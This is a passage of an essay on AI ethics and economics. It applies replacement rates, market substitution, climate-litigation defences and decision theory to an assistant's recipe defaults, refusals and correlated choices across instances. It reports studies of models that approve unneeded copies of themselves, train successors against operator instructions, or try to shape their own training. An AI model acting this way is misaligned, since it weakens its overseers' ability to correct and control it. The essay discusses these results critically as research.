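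Trammell (2024) explains the same result in *Ethical Consumerism* by imagining that an economy doubles in size. Suppose that buying one unit of a good raises production by half a unit in an economy of a billion people. With two billion people, the purchase moves the price half as far, but twice as many people react, so production still rises by about half a unit. A shopper's effect on supply therefore doesn't vanish as the economy grows. An assistant gains no advantage here from handling many interactions, since r is about the same for one dinner as for millions, as long as the price changes only slightly.

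The size of r depends on whether producers or buyers adjust more easily. Isaacs and colleagues used an estimate for American chicken in which a million extra purchases led to 760,000 more birds, which makes r 0.24. If r were similar for beef and half of the persuaded users cooked beef anyway, the remaining share would be 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, and the default would save about 83,000 tonnes a year.

Beef could be much worse than chicken in this respect. If ranchers always raise as many cattle as their grazing permits allow, S′ is close to zero and r is close to 1. Budolfson used those permits as an example of a buffer, but the cattle still go to market, and the price falls until somebody buys the beef. A binding legal cap on an industry's emissions has a similar effect, because when one customer holds back, the freed permit is used for another customer. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that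 r equals the share of a tax that producers bear. If a one-dollar tax on beef lowered the price ranchers received by 25 cents, r would be 0.25. Economists could therefore estimate r from past taxes without observing any ethical shoppers.

Replacement can also happen across markets. Trammell considers someone who thinks that a dollar's worth of chicken causes more misery than a dollar's worth of pork. If chicken farmers respond less to price than pork farmers and chicken buyers respond more, other people will eat most of the chicken this person gives up. That would favour giving up pork instead, unless cheaper pork draws people away from vegetables while cheaper chicken only draws them away from other meat. Similarly, when someone gives up beef and its price falls, the people who buy it cancel less of the emissions saving if they would otherwise have eaten chicken than if they would have eaten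 beans. Recommending a cleaner product can even backfire when its supply is fixed. If an assistant sends a shopper to buy a second-hand coat, the supply of old coats doesn't grow, and the person who would have bought that coat may buy a new one.

People have less reason to hold back if they understand that the total will fall by less than they cut. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers and found that 38% expected a change in their own consumption to change the total by a smaller amount, while 54% expected the total to change one for one. In the model with a single good, the mistaken belief of the 54% leads to the better outcome. People who correctly discount their own effect will together consume too much, even if they all care about the harm as much as an ideal planner would.

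### The excuse that someone else will

Companies often say that if they turned down harmful business, a competitor would take it. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find this excuse among doctors who overprescribe opioids and firms that sell weapons to dictators. They say it rests on three premises: the supplier would like to behave better but would lose market share by doing so, it cares about consequences, and its customers want the worse behaviour. Many people infer that competition erodes morality.

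Dewatripont and Tirole show that fiercer competition often doesn't weaken a supplier's reason to behave well. Suppose a stricter policy makes a service worth one dollar less to each customer. A supplier that adopts the policy and cuts its price by a dollar keeps all its customers. This costs it a dollar per customer whether it has one rival or fifty, so it should adopt the policy whenever it values the avoided harm at more than that. Fiercer competition makes customers quicker to leave, but it also reduces profit margins, so the supplier loses less money when one leaves. The two effects cancel out if prices can move freely, the cost of behaving well is proportional to sales, and the supplier cares about harm in proportion to how much it sells.

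This result concerns what suppliers choose to do, so we can't infer the size of r from it. But it does show that the excuse assumes good behaviour drives customers to rivals. An assistant may lose people to a competitor if it lectures them about beef, but suggesting a lentil dish they enjoy gives them no reason to leave.

The result fails when prices are fixed. A supplier that can't cut its price can attract customers only by lowering its standards, so more competition lowers standards further. A free assistant is in roughly this position because its price is already zero, although its developer could still compete by offering higher usage limits. The result can also fail for a very ethical supplier that would have to sell at a loss to keep its customers. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if customers want the worse behaviour and competition becomes intense enough, every supplier's standards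 approach those of the least ethical one. For requests that many assistants refuse, that supplier might be a company hosting an open-weight model with its restrictions removed.

The equation for the price channel shows why other sellers can easily replace what one supplier withholds. Supply and demand swap roles when a seller holds back. If a farm in the earlier example withholds four tonnes of beef, the price rises by a dollar, other farms produce three tonnes more, and buyers go without one. The replacement rate, r, is now 3/4 instead of 1/4. It approaches 1 as other sellers find it easier to produce more, and an assistant can supply one more recipe at almost no cost. A refusal removes one of many suppliers but leaves the user's demand unchanged. If the assistant instead persuades the user to cook lentils, demand for beef falls, and r depends on how farms respond.

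People also behave differently when they believe someone else would cause the harm anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which people could either take €10 or save a mouse's life. In one version, each person's choice alone decided whether the mouse lived. In another, the mouse could survive only if that person and seven others all refused the money, and many more people took it. They were probably right that their own refusal would not have saved the mouse, but the mouse was unlikely to survive because all eight people could reason that way.

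### States and companies in court

An assistant's recipe policy affects emissions much more than one diner's habits do, but much less than a country's economy does. The Netherlands emitted about 164 million tonnes in 2020, roughly 750 times the gross saving from the lentil default. States and companies of intermediate size have used two versions of the inefficacy excuse to defend their emissions in court. The "drop in the ocean" defence is that their share of world emissions is tiny. The "perfect substitution" defence is that someone else would emit whatever they didn't, which means that r is 1. The first defence repeats the mistake about small shares that Venkatesh identified, but the second would be a good argument if it were true.

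The Dutch state argued in court that its share of global emissions was too small to matter, and lost. In a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, a court ordered the state in 2015 to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. *Developments in Legal Arguments and Defences*, a guide from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that if a small share were a defence, a country could "easily evade its partial responsibility" by pointing to other countries.

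Shell has had mixed success with the substitution defence. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued the company over all its emissions, including Scope 3 emissions, which here come mainly from customers burning its fuel. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered a 45% cut by 2030 and, as BIICL reports, rejected the argument that other companies would fully make up the difference. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues explain in *Corporate defences in climate litigation* that the appeal judges still thought Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, and rejected the argument that its share was too small to matter. But the judges found no scientific consensus on what percentage a single company should cut. On Scope 3 they accepted the substitution argument, concluding that Milieudefensie didn't have a strong enough interest in an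 order that Shell sell less fuel if other suppliers would sell it instead.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, which held a hearing on May 22, 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports Shell's view that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the court will consider only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their factual findings adequately, so neither side can bring new evidence about substitution. The ruling is expected in the first half of 2027 according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, or in the second or third quarter according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

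In April 2026 Milieudefensie began a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas. That could change the substitution argument. A competitor can sell the same fuel if Shell only stops reselling what other companies produce. But if Shell pumps less oil, the price rises, so other producers pump more and some customers use less. By the equation above, r is then below 1 unless buyers ignore the price or other producers can expand without limit at the same cost.

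Courts elsewhere also disagree. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that a Swiss court rejected the substitution argument in December 2025, when it let Indonesian islanders proceed with a case against the cement company Holcim. Holcim has appealed. A German court decided that the energy company RWE could in principle be liable with a share of about 0.38% of global industrial emissions, but it dismissed the claim because the flood risk to the claimant's home was too low. But in May 2026, in cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the German Federal Court of Justice did not accept that courts have a role in setting companies' duties to cut emissions, Chambers reports. A month later, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026), a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn.

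### What changed after Urgenda

The Netherlands met the court's target, with 2020 emissions 25.5% below their 1990 level. Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, compared this with what would probably have happened without the case and concluded that the target was met mainly because of the pandemic and cheap natural gas. The government took no measures in response to the case until 2019, and those it then took reduced 2020 emissions by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the 1990 level.

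Almost all of that came from closing the Hemweg coal plant five years early. The plant emitted an estimated 2.4 million tonnes in 2019, but Mayer credits the closure with only 1.2 million. A similar Dutch plant that stayed open cut its emissions by 49% in 2020, so Hemweg would probably have burned much less coal anyway. Mayer also assumes that imported electricity replaced the plant's output, which moved emissions abroad. Another measure, a tax on imported waste, increased total emissions because some British rubbish went to landfill in Britain instead of being burned for energy in Dutch plants. Mayer estimates that the measures together will raise global emissions by 0.3 million tonnes between 2020 and 2029, which makes r slightly more than 1.

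An increase of 30,000 tonnes a year is much smaller than the uncertainties Mayer acknowledges, so the safer conclusion is that the measures had roughly no effect on global emissions. The estimate also excludes the case's political influence. Other scholars expected the case to encourage stricter policies and more lawsuits. Mayer, who had previously criticized its legal reasoning, thinks it may have hindered climate policy as much as it helped.

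Mayer's findings don't show that the Supreme Court was wrong, because the court was deciding what the Netherlands owed as its part of a shared task. It had good reason not to let each country excuse itself by pointing to the others. That reasoning holds whatever r is, so it doesn't establish how much Dutch cuts lower global emissions. Walker-Crawford and colleagues see the same division in other cases, where claimants tend to rely on a duty not to cause foreseeable harm, whatever others do, while companies tend to focus on whether a cut would reduce total emissions. A developer could likewise be responsible for what its assistant supplies even if withholding it would change little. Whether the assistant has reason to refuse to take part in such a case is a question about character rather than effects.

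### Choosing the baseline

To halve the credit for the Hemweg closure, Mayer had to decide what to compare it with. Tappin argues that research on chatbots often gets this step wrong. One prominent study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did and concluded that such flattery is harmful. But the humans in that comparison were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague is more likely to talk to a spouse or friend, who may be even more flattering than the chatbot. How useful a chatbot seems also depends on the alternative. In another study, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online, while watching YouTube didn't reduce it at all.

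The choice of baseline can also change whether a recipe policy counts as harmful. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which suggests beef in 60% of its dinner ideas, replaced a website that suggested beef 70% of the time. Over a million requests, the model makes 100,000 fewer beef suggestions than the website would have, so its arrival may have reduced emissions. But if its developer could easily lower the rate to 50%, keeping it at 60% leads to 100,000 more beef suggestions than the lower rate would.

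To decide whether the assistant should hold back, the developer needs to compare the same assistant with and without the change, including how users, rivals and markets would respond. The website matters only if some users would go back to it. A comparison with a world without assistants measures whether the product has been good or bad overall, but even a good overall effect doesn't excuse a default that the developer could easily improve.

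The baseline also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to make a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. Tappin found nothing in the law or its guidelines specifying whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information.

The alternatives can also change as assistants spread. Tappin imagines that the friend you would have called is now busy with a chatbot. If recipe websites lose their visitors and close, a refused user has fewer places to go, and r falls. A developer with a large share of users therefore can't assume that a replacement rate measured today will still apply in five years, especially if its own product is driving the alternatives out of business.

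### When rivals copy the policy

If rivals adopt the lentil default because one developer did so first, the savings among their users count as effects of that developer's choice. If those savings are half as large as the first developer's own and nothing else offsets the total, r is −0.5 and the net saving rises from 219,000 to 328,500 tonnes. If the rivals would have changed their defaults anyway, the first developer can't count their savings.

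Dewatripont and Tirole give two reasons why good behaviour can spread when prices are fixed and customers want the worse behaviour. Once a rival raises its standards, a supplier has less to fear from losing customers to it, and so can more easily raise its own. Taking customers from a scrupulous rival also does more harm than taking them from an unscrupulous one, which discourages a supplier that cares about total harm. The same market can therefore settle at either a high or a low standard. Bad behaviour also spreads, and they cite how Purdue Pharma's aggressive opioid marketing influenced other drug companies. None of this evidence comes from AI assistants, and a rival might instead respond to higher standards by advertising that its assistant doesn't lecture users about eating beef.

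Whether other developers adopt the same policy matters more for refusals than for defaults. Suppose there are five assistants, and refused users always go to one that will still answer. Refusals don't reduce the harm until all five refuse, and even then only if users can't turn to a cookbook or an open-weight model. While all five still answer, each developer can truthfully say that someone else will, but this may be true only because the others are reasoning the same way. A developer that lists lentils first by default, however, changes some of its own users' meals even if the others go on suggesting beef.

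A developer that wants rivals to copy its new default could publish evidence that users liked it and kept using the assistant, since rivals' main reason not to follow is fear of losing users. Developers could also agree on a shared policy, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole note that the European Commission's guidelines on such agreements now include a chapter on sustainability.

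## Can a single reply count as choosing the whole policy?

A developer that changes a model's default recipe changes billions of replies, while an instance that suggests lentils changes only one dinner. The other instances would have written the same replies whatever this one wrote. So the instance could plead inefficacy as the diner does, accepting that the policy does serious harm but pointing out that it is writing only one reply, not the policy.

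This excuse often makes no difference to what the instance should do, because an instance that counts only its own 30 grams reaches the same conclusion as a developer that counts 219,000 tonnes. The two can disagree when the effect of one reply depends on how many others are like it, as with the restaurant chain's buffer.

They can also disagree about refusals, because a refused user can open a new conversation and ask the same model again. Suppose the user is willing to ask three times, and each instance refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. After a first refusal, the chance that both later instances also refuse is 1%, so the user gets the answer anyway 99% of the time. If each instance refuses with probability 0.9, that falls to 19%. How much one refusal achieves therefore depends on what the other instances do, which the refusing instance doesn't control.

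### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Decision theorists study this kind of problem with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Suppose two copies of one model receive the same prompt and must each cooperate or defect without communicating. A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two, so each ends up with one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it brings about. Neither copy can affect the other's choice, so a causal reasoner treats that choice as fixed. Defecting earns two points instead of one if the other copy cooperates, and zero instead of minus one if the other copy defects. Defecting is better either way, so two causal reasoners both defect and each get zero points.

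Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect to happen, given that it acts that way. A copy that cooperates has good evidence that the other copy, with the same weights and prompt, is cooperating too. It expects one point from cooperating and none from defecting, so it cooperates. This is a correlated choice, one that tends to match the choices of other instances because the same model makes them.

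An evidential reasoner can still favor cooperating when the match between the copies is imperfect. Let a be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one does, and c the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. The expected score is 2a − 1 for cooperating and 2c for defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when a − c is greater than one half. If noise replaced the other copy's choice with a coin flip a fifth of the time, a would be 0.9 and c would be 0.1, and cooperating would still be better.

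But copies can agree often without their choices being evidence about each other. Suppose two copies know that their model cooperates 90% of the time, and the software makes a separate random draw for each. They will agree 82% of the time. Yet a copy whose draw comes up "cooperate" learns nothing about the other draw, so a and c are both 0.9, and even an evidential reasoner should defect. A copy's choice is evidence about another's only if it reveals something about the model that the copy making the choice didn't already know.

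The dilemma also depends on each copy caring only about its own score. If both wanted the highest total, a causal reasoner would cooperate, because cooperating would add one point to the total whatever the other copy did. Instances that all care about the climate, or about chickens, share a goal in this way. They aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can still fail to coordinate.

### Not knowing which copy you are

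Before the dilemma begins, a causal reasoner would want both copies committed to cooperating, but once it begins, the reasoner defects. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether causal decision theory can recommend the policy that was best in advance if the agent is unsure which copy it is.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put in the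 million. If it is the real agent, taking only the closed box costs $1,000. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking only the closed box is worth $499,500 more on average, so a causal reasoner does that.

The same reasoning works in the copies' dilemma. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be either copy, and count only the first copy's score. Cooperating lowers that score by one point if the agent is the first copy and raises it by two if it is the second, so the expected gain is half a point. Awkwardly, the agent must care about the first copy's score even if it turns out to be the second. An assistant's instances avoid this problem if they all care about the same harm. They also don't need to imagine a simulation, since each one really is one of many and usually can't tell which.

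Cooper and colleagues also consider agents that merely resemble each other. In one example, twin sisters Dorothea and Theodora reason similarly but not identically, and Theodora faces the choice twice because a drug erases her memory of the first time. In one version, Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's two choices as if it came from three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora usually following the majority. Dorothea should then think there is only a 1 in 7 chance that she is really Dorothea, which is a lot to believe in order to keep a decision theory.

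Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal reasoner when the others' behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's. If the dependence has sudden jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make that policy acceptable. Even when such beliefs exist, the best policy is only guaranteed to be among the acceptable ones. A worse policy may be acceptable too, which matters a great deal when there is a threshold.

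### Ten thousand instances and one threshold

Suppose 10,000 instances each answer one dinner question this month, and every user cooks what the assistant suggests. If at least 5,000 replies suggest lentils, a supplier cuts its beef order, and that cut is worth 20,000 points. Otherwise, the order stays the same. Each lentil dinner reduces its user's enjoyment by one point. If every instance suggests lentils, the total is 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000 points, and if every instance suggests beef, it is zero.

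The table shows what one instance expects to gain by suggesting lentils instead of beef, under three different beliefs about the other 9,999.

| Belief about the other instances | Causal gain | Evidential gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each suggests lentils with a known probability of 30% | −1 | −1 |
| All of them will do whatever this one does | −1 | +10,000 |
| All have the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | +1 | about +6,700 |

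With a known rate of 30%, the others will produce about 3,000 lentil replies. One more has practically no chance of bringing the total to 5,000, and it isn't evidence of anything, so both theories recommend beef.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree when all the instances are certain to give the same reply. To a causal reasoner, the other instances have produced either no lentil replies or 9,999 of them. One more is useless in the first case and unnecessary in the second, so it suggests beef and saves its user a point. All 10,000 instances reason the same way and lose the 10,000 points they could have had. An evidential reasoner suggests lentils because the outcome is better if every instance suggests lentils than if every instance suggests beef.

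When the instance has no information about the rate, both theories recommend lentils, though for different reasons. Any number of lentil replies from the others is equally likely, so this reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the 5,000. That chance is worth two points, and choosing lentils loses only one. This is the expected-effect argument, which needs no correlation. For an evidential reasoner, the choice also affects the probability that the model's rate is above one half, which is 75% if this instance suggests lentils and 25% if it suggests beef.

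Suppose someone could choose one rate for all the instances in advance. The best choice is about 52%, which yields about 14,800 points because it almost guarantees the cut while letting nearly half the users have beef. A causal reasoner that knows the others are following this rule has no reason to depart from it. The chance that its own reply completes the 5,000 is then about 1 in 20,000, so the expected gain from suggesting lentils exactly equals the loss. Cooper and colleagues prove this kind of agreement between causal reasoning and the best policy. But a causal reasoner also has no reason to depart from a rule of always suggesting beef, since one lentil reply among 10,000 achieves nothing. Causal reasoning can therefore keep the instances at whichever policy they already follow, even a terrible one.

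### How language models answer these problems

An informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, gave seven models Newcomb's problem, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. All seven took one box. When the prize in the closed box was cut from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek assumed the predictor was right 99% of the time and calculated an expected payoff of $990.99 for taking one box and $1,010.01 for taking both. Grok made nearly the same calculation but still took one box.

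The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, because evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes with those numbers. The models that didn't switch may have been repeating the usual answer to a familiar puzzle. Each model answered only a few times, and its stated confidence changed with the wording, so the test is weak evidence of what any of them would do in an unfamiliar case.

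The post also reports the models' answers to a hypothetical problem in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On simple evidential reasoning, one shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Every model that answered chose to smoke. Together with the Newcomb answers, this fits functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. On that theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. That includes other instances of the same model, but not a gene that merely influences the agent.

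A causal theorist can reply that training is much more like the gene than this allows, because it happened in the past, it shapes what every instance does, and no instance can change it. Functional theorists answer that the instances' replies come from the same computation, while the cancer doesn't come from anyone's reasoning about smoking. This kind of reasoning, on which an instance could have chosen otherwise, has some appeal when the instance works through the dinner question carefully, but much less when it simply writes down the recipe its training made most likely.

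Training can also change how a model reasons about its copies. In one experiment, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the copies' dilemma. For each version, the model made 16 attempts at a time. The researchers scored each attempt by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

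This favours defection. If 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate, each cooperator averages about 0.47 points and each defector averages 1.6. Training then makes defection more likely, until every attempt defects and scores nothing. If all 16 had cooperated, each would have scored a full point, but the method could not reinforce that because it only reinforces attempts that score differently from their group.

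After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 24 of 130 questions about decision theory, it switched from an answer that only evidential theorists accept to one that only causal theorists accept, and it switched the other way on two. It never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 samples afterwards.

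Ordinary training is unlikely to contain such pure examples of the dilemma, so the effect could be much smaller in commercial models. A developer could also train against it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Still, the result complicates the idea that an instance could choose the policy by reasoning well about its copies, because the developer's training can change how it reasons about them.

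### Why instances don't always match

Even a model with settled views on decision theory gives different replies in different conversations, partly because sampling is random but more because real prompts are rarely identical. One user mentions a vegetarian daughter, and another mentions a freezer full of mince. The reply to either user is evidence about how the model answers similar messages, but hardly any evidence about how it answers the rest.

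Companies that build on a model also give it their own instructions. Suppose that in the threshold case, 6,000 of the 10,000 instances work for steakhouses that have told them to recommend beef. Even if the other 4,000 all choose lentils, they fall short of the 5,000 needed for the cut, and their users lose 4,000 points with no benefit. If only 2,000 instances had such instructions, the other 8,000 could bring about the cut, for a net gain of 12,000 points. An evidential reasoner therefore needs to know roughly how many instances are free to choose as it does, and an instance that sees only its own conversation has little chance of finding out.

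Another problem is that the more unusual an instance's reasoning is, the less it can claim to be choosing for all instances. Most instances that receive a dinner question answer it without considering what their reply reveals about other replies. An instance that does consider this, perhaps because its user is a philosopher, has evidence mainly about other instances that also consider it, and there may be only a few hundred of them.

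### Which thing is the agent?

We might hope to avoid all this by treating the model as a single agent that acts through its instances. A person who buys a chicken every week is one person with a habit, not a series of correlated buyers. If one agent gives all seven billion dinner suggestions, it seems odd for that agent to defend each one by saying it is only a single suggestion.

*Where is the Mind?* compares several candidates for what the agent is. One is the instance view, on which each conversation has a separate mind. The main argument for this view is that a great deal of information besides the words the user sees passes from one moment of a conversation to the next. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before beginning the line. That representation then influenced each word leading up to the rhyme.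 No such information passes between separate conversations.

On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery inside a model that becomes active when the model takes on a particular character, such as the helpful assistant. One assistant mind could then be present in millions of conversations at once. The paper compares this to the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors upload his mind, run many copies of it in parallel, and wipe their memories every day. All the copies seem to be him, even though none knows what the others are doing. The obvious objection is that such a mind could hold contradictory beliefs, because users in different conversations had told it different things. If a model behaves too differently across contexts to have one stable character, it may contain several such minds.

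If the model-persona view is right, it would be fair to attribute the whole year's beef suggestions to one agent, which seems relevant to blame. But that agent still couldn't decide the year's suggestions in one conversation. A person who resolves on Monday to eat less chicken can remember the resolution on Tuesday, but the assistant in one conversation can't pass a resolution to the assistant in the next. Calling them the same agent doesn't make one reply cause the others, so the table for the 10,000 instances doesn't change.

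What a model takes itself to be could still affect how it chooses. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to use "I" in five ways: for their weights, for the single running instance, for the whole family of related models, for their goal, or for their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so the models learned only what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist.

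They then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was the same self. The original models almost never said yes. Models that identified with their weights said yes 70% of the time, those that identified with their preferences said yes 83% of the time, and those that identified with a single instance never did. The models also differed when a maintainer proposed shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to an identical one. Those that identified with their preferences approved 84% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models and 11% for those that identified with an instance.

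This suggests that a developer could deal with an instance's excuse by teaching the model that it is all of its instances, so that each one would consider what to suggest for dinner on behalf of them all. But Hao and Ho also found side effects too worrying to accept in exchange for better recipe suggestions. The models that could regard a copy as themselves were about three times as likely as the original models to approve an unnecessary copy of their own deployment. Some also became much more likely to go against their operator's instructions by training a successor as a continuation of themselves.

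Hao and Ho's evidence is limited because they trained each version only once and had the models choose from fixed options in imaginary scenarios. Those scenarios were about shutdown, copying and successors, so it is a further guess that a model with a broader idea of itself would show more restraint about a collective harm.

### The developer chooses the policy

A much simpler answer is that the developer's choice causes all the replies in the ordinary sense, because the developer trains the weights that every instance runs on. In the threshold case, a developer that sets the lentil rate at 52% causes the supplier's cut. The developer doesn't need to use evidential reasoning or consider which copy it is.

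Developers also write down some of the policies they want. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) separates the reasons for a policy from the instructions that carry it out. It begins with an overview intended mainly for human readers, and the rest consists of instructions to the model. In the overview, OpenAI points out that AI "interacts with hundreds of millions of users" and so carries risks of harm, which some of the rules are meant to reduce.

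Those rules differ in how easily they can be overridden. Root-level rules apply to every instance, and neither users nor the companies building on the model can change them. Guidelines are defaults that even hints from the context can override. A preference for lentils would fit among the guidelines, since a user could override it by asking for beef stew. OpenAI says it writes defaults down because, although the assistant could in theory derive some of them from broader principles, doing so during each conversation would be impractical and would make its behaviour less predictable. Asking each instance to estimate cattle supply and the habits of 9,999 other copies before suggesting a meal would cause the same problems.

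OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Whether those are the consequences of one reply or of the whole policy matters little for an average recipe but a lot near a threshold.

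Newsroom America also describes how OpenAI divides up control. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models. Other developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. So OpenAI isn't the only one making policy. A supermarket that builds a recipe assistant chooses what thousands of its customers see first, and it may know far better than OpenAI how its orders respond to sales.

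"The developer chooses" is a simplification in another way too. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products don't yet fully follow the Spec. Probably nobody decided that a model should suggest beef 60% of the time. Such a rate can emerge from the recipes in its training data without anyone noticing. But the developer, unlike an instance, can measure the rate and change it, and leaving it alone after measuring it would also be a choice.

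### What remains for the instance

A reply can causally affect the policy in one way. During reinforcement learning, developers reward some of a model's replies and so make similar ones more likely, as in the Kimi experiment. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that a model in training sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be excluded from training.

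An instance that expects its reply to be used in training therefore has slightly more influence than a diner, though one reply among the many in a training run usually won't change much. Using this influence deliberately is also risky, because an instance that tried to make its preferred recipes permanent would be working against the developer's ability to correct it. KIberblick reports that the new Spec tells models not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

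Suppose instead that an instance ignores its guidance and suggests lentils where the developer wanted no preference. This achieves almost nothing unless other instances do the same. If the same reasoning persuades them all, the model has a new policy that no human has approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new version's warning about a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or what future society should choose. Correlated choice makes this warning more urgent, because an instance should be less willing to act on its own authority the more it is really choosing for all the others.

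An instance can still think about the whole policy when the developer asks it to. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. The instance only has to work out which reply would be best as a general answer. It doesn't have to believe that its reply causes the other 999 replies, or even that it is evidence about them. The developer's training then makes other instances approach the question the same way. Diners differ because nobody has designed them all and asked each one to order as if choosing for everyone.

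This also means that when the developer's guidance doesn't cover a request, the instance can follow the default it thinks the developer would defend for every user with a similar request. In the threshold case, the instance would need to know that the threshold exists, which it usually won't. So the developer can't leave the problem entirely to the instance. If the developer wants the 52% rule, it has to do the research and train the model to follow that rule.

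When an instance thinks the guidance itself is wrong, it can object openly. Mowshowitz reports that, under the new Spec, the model is supposed to flag its disagreements with decisions already made. One objection in one conversation will probably go unread. But instances of the same model are likely to object to the same things, and a developer that finds 1,000 similar objections to a default in its records can change that default for everyone.

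## If the policy makes a difference, is the appeal to virtue still needed?

A developer deciding whether its assistant should suggest lentils first can point to the effects of that choice. Under the earlier assumptions, the new default would save 219,000 tonnes of emissions a year, before accounting for any replacement. Someone going for a Sunday drive can't point to a similar effect, and philosophers developed the virtue answer for people like the driver. An assistant whose policy has real effects may not need that answer, but it has other uses, some of which still apply to an assistant.

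### Why a utilitarian might stop calculating

One of the best-known versions of the virtue answer is itself based on effects. Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, calls utilitarianism a "universal emulator": it tells people to adopt whatever way of thinking leads to the best outcomes, even if they have to borrow it from Aristotle. The argument goes roughly like this:

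1. Utilitarians want the best outcome, which for climate change requires a great many people to keep their emissions low.
2. People who decide by calculating will ask what everyone else is going to do. If enough others cut their emissions, one more cut is unnecessary. If too few do, it is useless.
3. So people who calculate will tend to defect, and the joint effort will collapse.
4. The best results therefore come from people whose restraint doesn't generally depend on their beliefs about what others do.
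5. Character traits can produce this kind of restraint, because they don't require a new calculation each time.
6. So utilitarians should cultivate those traits.

The requirement in step 4 is non-contingency, and the traits in step 6 are the "green virtues". Jamieson proposes mindfulness, which means appreciating how one's actions affect distant places and times. Galvagni describes how other philosophers have applied older virtues to the environment, including humility and temperance, the latter of which involves knowing when one has enough. Jamieson also considers cooperativeness, which few writers on virtue have discussed. A person with these virtues can still deliberate, but usually shouldn't decide what to do by guessing how much other people will emit.

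The second step is the weakest. It fits the causal reasoners in the earlier threshold case much better than it fits chicken. Isaacs and colleagues used an estimate on which buying one chicken leads farms to raise about three-quarters of a chicken, and that figure barely changes if a million other people buy more or less. A utilitarian shopper who accepts that estimate could redo the calculation every week without finding a reason to defect.

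Jamieson's conclusion is also conditional. He thinks that in some worlds people do best by focusing as precisely as possible on individual acts. He concludes that utilitarians should be virtue theorists "in this case and in this world", so we can ask whether an assistant's situation is the same.

### Judging acts by character

Sandler (2009), in *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, calls the inefficacy problem the problem of inconsequentialism and thinks an adequate environmental ethic has to solve it. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, can't solve it, because even a little fun outweighs an effect close to zero.

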